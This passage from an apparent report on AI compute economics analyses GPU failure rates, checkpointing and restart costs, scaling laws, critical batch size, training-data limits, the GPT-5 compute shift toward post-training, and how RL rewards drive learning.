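
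The time lost to restarts grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work grows only with the square root of that number. If a restart takes 10 minutes, restarts become the larger loss above about 61,000 GPUs when a save takes one minute, and above about 2,500 when it takes 2.5 seconds. A lab with fast checkpoints therefore gains little from making them even faster and would do better to shorten restarts.

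These estimates assume that failures are rare compared with everything else the run does. This works well enough at 20,000 GPUs with one-minute saves, where the table gives an effective training time of 82% and an exact calculation, which allows for failures during saves and restarts, gives 83%. At 100,000 GPUs, the exact figure is 55% rather than 41%, because the simple method adds up losses that overlap. The recommended save interval is less affected, at 7.8 minutes compared with an exact optimum of 7.2. At a million GPUs, failures would come every three minutes and the rule would give an interval of two and a half minutes between saves. The run would often lose the same piece of work more than once, which the t/2 in the formula does not account for.

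ByteDance has nearly eliminated the time training loses to saving checkpoints. Its software copies each GPU's state into the main memory of its own machine and of a machine in another group when the network is otherwise idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the blocking method in Megatron, a widely used training library. Saving at every step reduced utilisation by less than 0.9%. This frequency is also consistent with Young's rule. With a delay of 0.02 seconds per save, the example lab should save every 19 seconds, about the length of a training step in some of the largest runs.

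### Faults that let the run continue

Some faults slow training without stopping it, so they aren't counted as lost time. In synchronous training, every GPU goes at the pace of the slowest, so one overheated or badly connected machine can hold back thousands of others. Suppose a single machine at the example lab makes each training step 25% longer. The lab then gets only 80% as much done. In one day it loses the equivalent of 96,000 GPU-hours, worth $240,000, even though its effective training time is still recorded as 100%.

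Estimates of the usual slowdown vary widely. Meta's engineers saw the speed of the Llama 3 run vary by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on handling interruptions, cites a study called Falcon, in which competing background programs and network problems slowed training by 34.59% on average. That average cannot be typical of well-run clusters, because frontier labs report utilisation too high to allow it. The figure is more useful as a warning of how much training can slow when nobody is looking for slow machines.

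Finding the machines that cause a slowdown takes special tools, since all the machines slow down together. ByteDance's software takes a snapshot of the processes every 10 seconds, flags the most unusual-looking group, and after five rounds removes the group it has flagged most often. In one case, a diagnostic tool had caused the slowdown by removing a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed speed.

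Silent data corruption is worse, because the chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. When the groups add up their gradients, one bad number spreads to every copy of the model. The loss may then jump or become NaN (not a number), but by then the source is hard to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. The engineers traced all of them to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to values above 10 million.

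Manufacturers' tests miss many of these chips. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of them. When ordinary tests find nothing, the engineers treat the machines as a grid and rerun a smaller version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the bad row and the bad column cross. These two rounds of tests take time away from the run, but ByteDance's engineers needed them for only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs.

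The most worrying case is corruption too small for anyone to notice. Neural networks tolerate some error, so a slightly faulty chip can degrade a model or the result of an experiment without stopping the run. A researcher might then reject a good idea because the chip was faulty. No one knows how often this happens.

### How reliability has improved

In late 2021 a small team at Meta began training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The team published its logbook, which records the problems it ran into, often day by day. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training progressed during only about 59% of the elapsed time.

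Kokolis and colleagues later studied two of Meta's research clusters, which many teams shared. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure. The team projected 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for jobs on 131,072. These projections must assume a lower failure rate per GPU than the 1,024-GPU jobs had, because at that rate jobs on 16,384 GPUs would last only 30 minutes. The Llama 3 run, also on 16,384 GPUs, did better than projected, with 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions. On shared clusters, one team's failures can also delay another team's work. One job that kept crashing and restarting led to 548 preemptions, in which the scheduler pushes other jobs off their machines.

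*MegaScale* (2024) reports ByteDance's first run on more than 10,000 GPUs. The run trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilisation, 1.34 times what Megatron achieved. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on faults in cluster networks, reports that a production run lasting several weeks recovered from failures more than 100 times. The MegaScale system could detect a hang from a sudden drop in network traffic, but engineers still had to find the faulty machine manually.

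Automation has since taken over most of that work. Meta's engineers had to make significant manual interventions only three times during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and effective training time exceeded 90%. The 466 interruptions therefore lost less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average, including detection, restart and repeated work. The later run on about 32,000 GPUs reached 95–97%, and ByteDance reached up to 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

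Raw failure rates differ more than effective times do. The table below converts the published counts into GPU-hours per interruption. The ByteDance figures exclude planned code changes and assume 30-day months. The companies do not count interruptions in exactly the same way.

| Run | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters (Kokolis and colleagues) | 1,024 | 8,100 | not comparable |
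| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 50,700 | over 90% |
| Meta's later run (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | about 83,000 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, ordinary model (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | about 134,000 | up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | about 74,000 | slightly lower |

The two ByteDance runs used the same cluster, but the mixture-of-experts model failed almost twice as often. Wan and colleagues attribute that model's lower effective time to the amount of custom code it needed. So a lab should measure its own failure rate rather than use Meta's. At the highest rate in the table, one of the example lab's GPUs would fail every 24 minutes, and at the lowest, every 6.7 hours.

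ByteDance's three-month run had 175 incidents, including 20 planned code changes. The network paper mistakenly attributes 38,236 explicit failures to that run. Wan and colleagues counted those failures across the whole platform, which ran 778,135 jobs in that period.

Those code changes show why a lab should not aim for perfect effective training time. Every change stops the run, but ByteDance's engineers used the stops to install faster code, and utilisation rose by a factor of 1.25 over one run and 1.58 over the other. Going from 97% to 100% effective time would have gained only 3%. Once a cluster is this reliable, engineers can usually gain more by making healthy GPUs faster, for instance by reducing the time they spend communicating.

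Reinforcement learning needs different protection from failures because some GPUs in an RL run generate attempts at tasks while others update the model. Restarting everything would discard unfinished attempts on working machines. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) introduced RobustRL, which restarts only the role that failed and reconnects it to the rest. The paper describes it as the first system to protect every GPU role in RL training, which suggests that RL is behind pre-training in reliability. Public figures for effective time in large RL runs are scarce.

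### Runs on 100,000 GPUs

The methods that worked at 32,000 GPUs do not work as well at three times the size. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. They also found that restarting takes longer on a larger cluster. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Even with spares ready, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a run stops for 10 minutes out of every 18, effective training time is 8/18, or 44%.

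They avoid restarting the whole cluster after a failure by dividing it into replicas, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue with slightly less data per step. Once repaired, the replica copies the current state from a healthy one. While it catches up, it adds zeros to the sum of gradients, and applying the resulting update leaves it identical to the others.

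With 12 replicas, the whole cluster would stop for 3 minutes per failure and run at 11/12 of its capacity for the other 7 minutes of the repair. Effective training time is then (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. (The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, but the published result is right.)

Both percentages are calculations based on little evidence. The team could run only one short test of the new method on 98,000 GPUs. Stopping a replica delayed the cluster by about three minutes, and bringing it back added another 100 seconds. The total of 4.7 minutes would give an effective time of 71%. The engineers traced half of the first delay to a bug and to a system that smooths power use, and they expect fixes for both to cut the total to about three minutes. Smaller tests on 256 GPUs found no lasting damage to the model's accuracy when replicas dropped out and returned.

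The 44% also depends on the failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in the 32,000-GPU run. If each server holds eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean about 50 minutes between failures, almost three times the interval they assume. They do not explain the difference. A new cluster spread over several buildings may well fail more often, but the case for the new method depends a good deal on which rate is used.

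| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs | Effective time, full restart | Effective time, replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Salpekar and colleagues | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 3 run | 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU run | 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

These figures leave out the work that a full restart has to repeat, so they make the old method look somewhat better than it is. Even so, the new method is better in every row. At the example lab's prices, 100,000 GPUs cost $2.2 billion a year, and the improvement is worth about $790 million at the first rate and $280 million at the last. Both amounts are far more than any team of engineers costs. For a company that runs jobs of this size with full restarts, reliability would be the bottleneck by the definition used here, until its engineers fixed the problem.

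Other researchers would use spare computation instead. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues that restarts can take up most of the time in runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. In its design, several groups of GPUs hold the same pieces of data, so another group can supply the missing gradients when a machine fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40–50% compared with traditional replication, which repeats all the work. But the design still takes two to three times the computation of an unprotected run, which is a lot of extra computation given that Meta's replicas ran at full speed as long as nothing failed.

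### Whether failures limit the size of a run

In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024), Alexander Erben and Ege Erdil argue that clusters can keep growing. Starting from the Llama 3 failure rate, they calculate the cluster size at which the time between failures would equal the time needed to save a checkpoint. If a save takes 2.5 seconds, that size is about 70 million GPUs, 40 times the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. If GPUs store copies of one another's state in their own memory, a save takes about 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million GPUs. A cluster that large would train a larger model, which has more state to save, but it would also have more network capacity for saving it. Accounting for both, Erben and Erdil find that failures set no practical limit on cluster size.

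Two of their supporting points have held up well. They argued that spare machines would be cheap even if repairs took a day, because a million GPUs would need only about 480 spare servers, or 0.4% of the total. ByteDance's experience with its spares is consistent with this. They also wrote that only Google had demonstrated recovery from copies in memory, and ByteDance has since used a version of the method in production.

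The formula behind the 70 million GPU figure counts the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work, but leaves out the time it takes to get the cluster running again. Erben and Erdil separately estimate that loading a checkpoint alone takes about five minutes. If a full restart takes 10 minutes, as it did at Meta, a run on 300,000 GPUs would make little progress because failures would come every 10 minutes on average, and faster checkpoints would not help.

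Their conclusion can still hold despite this objection, but only if clusters stop restarting as a whole. With replicas, most of the GPUs keep working during a repair, and the time to reconnect depends mainly on the size of one replica. Each failure would still stop all the GPUs for about three minutes, and these stops would become the next limit as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues think a faster failure detector could shorten them. So there is no sign of a fixed limit on cluster size. Whether a lab loses 10% or 50% of a large cluster's time depends on its engineering, and it can lose a great deal of research long before its cluster is too large to train on at all.

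### What failures cost the rest of the research

Most research compute goes to experiments, which usually run on far fewer GPUs than a final run. They lose much less time to failures because each fault stops fewer GPUs, even though the number of faults per GPU-hour is the same. If the example lab divides its cluster into 100 jobs of 200 GPUs, each job fails about once every 10 days. With one-minute saves and 10-minute restarts, the loss falls from 18% to 1.2%. A test run of a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes 4,100 GPU-hours, has about an 8% chance of having a failure, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 136.

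The claim that unreliable clusters hold back research is therefore most plausible for final runs and the largest tests. For small tests, the best argument for it is the loss of people's time. Effective training time accounts for lost GPU time, but not for the days that researchers and engineers spend finding faults, writing monitoring tools and watching a job overnight.

Failures affect small teams most. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* describes Yi Tay's experience after he left Google to help found Reka, an AI start-up. Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Some had only minor problems, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that fails every three hours has about 17 times the failure rate per GPU of the cluster that trained Llama 3. Even two clusters from the same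 provider could differ greatly, and Tay calls this a "hardware lottery" because he found it almost impossible to tell in advance how reliable a cluster would be.

Clusters with stable machines could still be unusable. Some had storage so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out. On others, utilisation collapsed when a colleague copied a large amount of data. Some providers accidentally deleted a checkpoint. Reka's staff spent months building monitoring and checkpoint tools and installed their own file system. At Google, by contrast, the job that trained a model called UL2 was accidentally left running for a month and never failed. That job used Google's own TPU chips, but Tay suspects the quality of the hardware team mattered more than the type of chip.

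His account is one person's experience in a period when GPUs were scarce, and Reka still trained competitive models in less than a year. But public research teams report similar trouble. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, the team trained on a new cluster that had not yet entered regular service, so faulty GPUs and maintenance stops were more likely. After every interruption, someone had to resubmit the job by hand. If a 512-GPU job stops at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 9, the team loses about $9,000 of computing time. The report's remedy is to have the scheduler queue a follow-up job in advance.

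A large lab spreads the cost of better tools over many more GPUs than a start-up does. Suppose that keeping a cluster of any size healthy takes two engineers, at $1 million a year each. At the example lab, they are 1% of the research staff and cost as much as 91 GPUs, which is less than 0.5% of the cluster. At a start-up with ten researchers and 512 GPUs, they are a fifth of the staff and cost as much as 18% of the GPUs. The start-up could report the same 97% effective training time as ByteDance and still have lost a fifth of its research effort to the cluster. It might do better to pay a provider more to keep the machines working, since an extra 45 cents an hour per GPU would cost about as much as the two engineers and leave them free to do research.

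## What additional GPUs buy

Even in a cluster that never failed, doubling the number of GPUs would not make a model twice as good, because a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows. GPUs also spend more of their time exchanging data as their number rises. Engineers can reduce that time, but error falls just as slowly with compute on any hardware.

### How error falls with compute

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%. The scaling law given earlier includes a floor of error that training cannot remove, but this formula does not. Later formulas apply the power law only to the loss above that floor, called the reducible loss.

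Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of Chinchilla scaling, fitted such a formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. A/N^α is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error from too little text. Since training takes about 6ND FLOP, a lab with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both about 0.3, the exponent is about −0.15.

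If reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.15, doubling the compute multiplies it by 2^(−0.15), or 0.90, a cut of about 10%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.15), or roughly 100 times the compute. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses an exponent of 1/6, which gives a cut of 11% per doubling. The 3.4% cut in total loss from Kaplan and colleagues can describe the same improvement. If a third of the total loss is reducible, cutting that third by 10% lowers the total by 3.3%.

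Each doubling of the example lab's GPUs would remove about 10% of the remaining reducible loss, but would cost twice as much as the doubling before it. The lab pays $438 million a year for its GPUs. The first doubling would add $438 million a year, the second $876 million and the third $1.75 billion.

These figures are less exact than the formula makes them look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit Hoffmann's own data. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods, so the advice to increase parameters and text together still holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the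 law as a local empirical model that may not hold far outside the range of the data.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are poor evidence of what a model can do. The loss on a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.1, but the average over all the text falls by only 0.003. If the total loss is about 2, that is a drop of 0.15%, even though the model's arithmetic has become fairly dependable.

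Small gains also add up over long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a 300-step task 4.9% of the time. If the mistake rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, one doubling of compute would raise this to 6.6%, and ten doublings would raise it to 35%. But the mistake rate may not follow the loss so closely, and on some tasks it may hardly fall at all.

The Capabilities Index gives a rough check. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is associated with about 15 more points on the index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Part of that gain may come from better methods, since labs that train with more compute often use newer methods too.

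### Dividing one model among thousands of GPUs

To use many GPUs on one run, engineers have to divide the work. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text, and the copies add up their gradients after every step. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across several GPUs, which combine their results before the next layer starts. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, and the data passes from one group to the next. Large runs combine all three, and mixture-of-experts models can also spread their experts over different GPUs.

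Each method has its own overhead. In data parallelism, every copy of the model must receive about two numbers per parameter at each step, or 140 billion numbers for a 70-billion-parameter model, regardless of how much text it has just processed. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange at every layer, so it works best inside a single server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism moves little data but leaves GPUs idle at the start and end of each batch. With P stages and a batch split into m pieces, the idle share is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m). For eight stages, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. A newer schedule can remove the idle time for eight stages with only 15 pieces by postponing part of the gradient calculation until a GPU would otherwise be waiting.

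GPUs can send data and calculate at the same time, so communication adds no time as long as it finishes before the calculation does. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 to 2,048 H100s. They kept the amount of text on each GPU the same and used data parallelism that also divides the stored model among the GPUs. Above 128 GPUs, communication took longer than the calculation it overlapped with, so GPUs had to wait. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, the speed of each GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed text only ten times as fast, an average gain of 78% per doubling. Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, because chips draw nearly as much power while they wait, so each token took about 50% more energy.

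Much of this loss came from how Fernandez and colleagues divided the model. When they added tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs, speed rose by 53%. If that gain applied to the same run, each GPU would return to about 96% of its speed at 128 GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter model is also small for so many GPUs. ByteDance's MegaScale run reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs with a model 25 times as large, though utilisation depends on the chip as well as the software.

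The losses are harder to avoid when a lab adds GPUs to finish the same work sooner. Fernandez and colleagues fixed the batch at 32 examples and used the best division of work they could find, but utilisation still fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256, so training was less than six times as fast with 16 times the GPUs.

Faster chips can lower utilisation. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed more than tripled, but the speed of memory and of the links inside a server rose by only about half. On the same training job, utilisation fell from 60% to 41%. The H100 still did at least twice as much work, but a lab planning purchases from the advertised arithmetic speeds would have expected more than three times as much.

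### How large a batch can usefully be

A batch is the text a model processes between updates to its parameters. A batch of about 4 million tokens, cut into passages of 4,096 tokens, contains about 1,000 passages. Data parallelism can then use at most about 1,000 copies of the model, each processing a whole passage. To use all 20,000 of its GPUs on one run, the example lab would have to split each copy across about 20 GPUs. A larger batch would let the lab run more copies, which is easier than splitting each copy further.

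A larger batch helps only up to a point. Each batch is a sample from which the training software estimates the gradient. In a small batch, chance dominates the estimate, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. In a very large batch the estimate is already nearly exact, so more text barely improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the trade-off:

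(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A training run needs S steps and E examples to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest steps that can reach that loss, which takes a very large batch, and E_min is the fewest examples, which takes a very small one. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that batch size needs twice S_min steps and twice E_min examples.

If the lab then doubles the batch, the formula gives a fall in steps from 2 to 1.5 times the minimum, a cut of 25%, and a rise in examples from 2 to 3 times the minimum. Compute is proportional to the number of examples, so it rises by 50%.

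| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Steps | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| One half | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Four times | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Eight times | 0.56 | 4.5 |

On the example lab's 20,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 14.5 days and costs $17.4 million. If the lab is already at the critical batch size and rents another 20,000 GPUs to double the batch, the run takes 10.9 days and costs $26 million. The lab pays about $2.4 million for each day it saves, even if communication between GPUs adds no overhead. That could be worthwhile just before a product launch, but for most experiments the lab would do better to start a second run on the extra GPUs.

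McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch size ranged from tens of thousands of examples in image recognition to millions in a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. This size grows during training, because as a model improves, it takes more examples to estimate which adjustments will improve it further. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it reached 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training for their largest language models.

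More recent work links the critical batch size to the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a published fit in which the critical size is 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. The fit gives about 4 million tokens for a run on 140 billion, like the 7-billion-parameter test in the earlier table, and 1.2 million for a run on 10.4 billion. However, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on 10.4 billion tokens in which batches of up to 2 million tokens hardly affected the best loss. The optimiser may explain the difference.

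The critical batch size also depends on how it is defined. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* defines it as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would require. By the 2018 formula, that is only a fifth of the critical size that McCandlish and colleagues define, so a lab that confused the two could badly misjudge how many GPUs a run can use. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* also questions the usual practice of estimating the critical size from gradient noise, because it depends on strong assumptions. But *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a scaling law with separate terms for steps and batch size to a large set of runs, and reports that its results match earlier findings on critical batch size. It is safest for a lab to test several batch sizes on its own model.

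### Where data movement would cap a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, writing for Epoch AI, simulated how large a three-month run could become before moving data seriously slowed it down. For an ordinary model on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the example lab's assumed speed and price, a run of that size would need about 6.3 million GPUs and cost $35 billion. Those GPUs would have 3.6 times the computing capacity Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The simulation ignores failures, which would add time.

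Beyond this point a lab could still train larger models, though less efficiently, until it reached a limit set by delays. Layers must run in order, and so must training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. In a model with 100 blocks, a step contains 400 multiplications that must happen one after another, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and about 2.2 billion steps could fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More GPUs would not raise this limit, because they could not shorten the steps.

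Batch size has a large effect on both limits. Doubling the batch with the same number of layers quadruples the largest possible training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute allows a batch only 1.5 times as large. DeepSeek's researchers reported growth closer to the cube root, which would move the point at which utilisation falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far more than any company could afford. Faster links would help less. If every GPU had links as fast as those inside a server, utilisation would start to fall at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So data movement does not yet prevent frontier labs from training larger models, and whether it ever will depends mostly on how fast usable batches grow.

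For a lab with a few thousand or tens of thousands of GPUs, communication between GPUs wastes money but has little effect on the final loss. If doubling the GPUs raises training speed by 78%, the average Fernandez and colleagues measured, a run of the same length cuts the reducible loss by 8.3%, compared with 9.9% if the speed had doubled. Twice the GPUs can also run twice as many separate experiments at full efficiency, and the gain then depends on whether the lab has enough ideas worth testing.

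### When text runs short

More compute lowers the loss at the rates given so far only if the supply of text also grows. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a lab with no new text can reduce the error from having too few parameters but not the error from having too little data. If α and β are equal, as in the table, which uses 0.3 for both, the two errors are the same size at the compute-optimal balance of parameters and data. From that point, adding compute without new text can remove at most half of the reducible loss.

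| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss, enough text | Cut in reducible loss, no new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 29% | 25% |
| 100 times | 50% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 65% | 44% |

A lab that has just run out of new training text still gets nearly the full benefit from its next doubling of compute. The shortage significantly reduces the benefit only after several more doublings.

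At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ uses about 58 trillion. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that two leading Chinese open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, were each trained on about 15 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run, which uses up the supply of training data even faster. Ilya Sutskever, quoted in CoRecursive's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, told a conference that pre-training as we know it would end because there is only one internet.

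OpenAI appeared to confirm this with GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in early 2025. In a recorded discussion that April, the team said, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* took this to mean that high-quality data had replaced compute as the main limit. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* says only that data limited the team in certain respects, and adds that scaling laws continued to hold at the new size.

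Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the discussion, places the remark next to a question about how far "classical pre-trained models" could go. The remark implies that learning more from each token had become more valuable, but it does not say that OpenAI's researchers had all the GPUs they wanted for experiments. Under the assumptions in the table, a method that got twice as much out of each token would cut the reducible loss by 9.4% with no extra compute. Without such a method or new text, the lab would have to double its compute to get the same cut, which would add $1.7 billion to the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run at the example lab's prices. Finding such a method takes researchers, and they need GPUs to test it.

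### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Many people took this as proof that scaling had stopped working.

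Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for the money. Post-training covers everything a lab does to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Since the gains would be similar, post-training offered about 100 times the return per dollar.

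Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It calls this a rough figure based on limited data, and the reduction depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive because the model has to attempt every task many times. GPT-4.5 was already expensive to run, with a launch price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed the company considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI argues that scaling post-training further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the time or compute for, or post-training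 data it did not have. So even on this account, a shortage of compute for experiments may help explain why the training run was small.

Compute had moved to other uses, and OpenAI was buying more of it. Its projected R&D compute spending for 2025 was up about 80%. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, experiments already used most of the company's computing capacity in 2024, more than training runs and customers combined. OpenAI probably would not have increased its spending so quickly if it had stopped finding compute useful for research.

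GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, extrapolated from the benchmark results of eight Llama 3 models to ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. This is good evidence that pre-training still worked. But GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and one estimate is that pre-training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have been well above a trend based on compute alone. Either OpenAI's methods had improved less than that, or the benchmarks missed some of the gain.

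Other models also give reason to doubt that a larger training run is enough to put a lab in the lead. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that pre-training would hit diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning took over. The scaling laws had implied diminishing returns since 2020, but labs now had a cheaper way to improve their models.

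That advantage shrinks as labs scale up post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at $2 million would match a $200 million pre-training run after eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pre-training. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later, and a good estimate of its training compute would test the prediction. Epoch AI also said the prediction might fail because labs could run short of pre-training text or RL environments before they run short of GPUs.

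## When the reward or the feedback sets the ceiling

As labs move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the value of each GPU depends more on the scores used to train the model. More compute helps only if those scores reflect good work and the tasks are still hard enough to learn from.

### How a score changes the model

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets four right. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common family of methods, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the right answers become more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

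If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64, so tasks have to suit the model's current ability. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and start-ups that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become too easy as the model improves, and somebody has to supply harder ones.

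Even a well-chosen task gives little information for the compute it takes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts pre-training, where the model gets feedback on every token, with RL, where it may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, it generates 32 million tokens for at most 64 bits.

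### Where the score comes from

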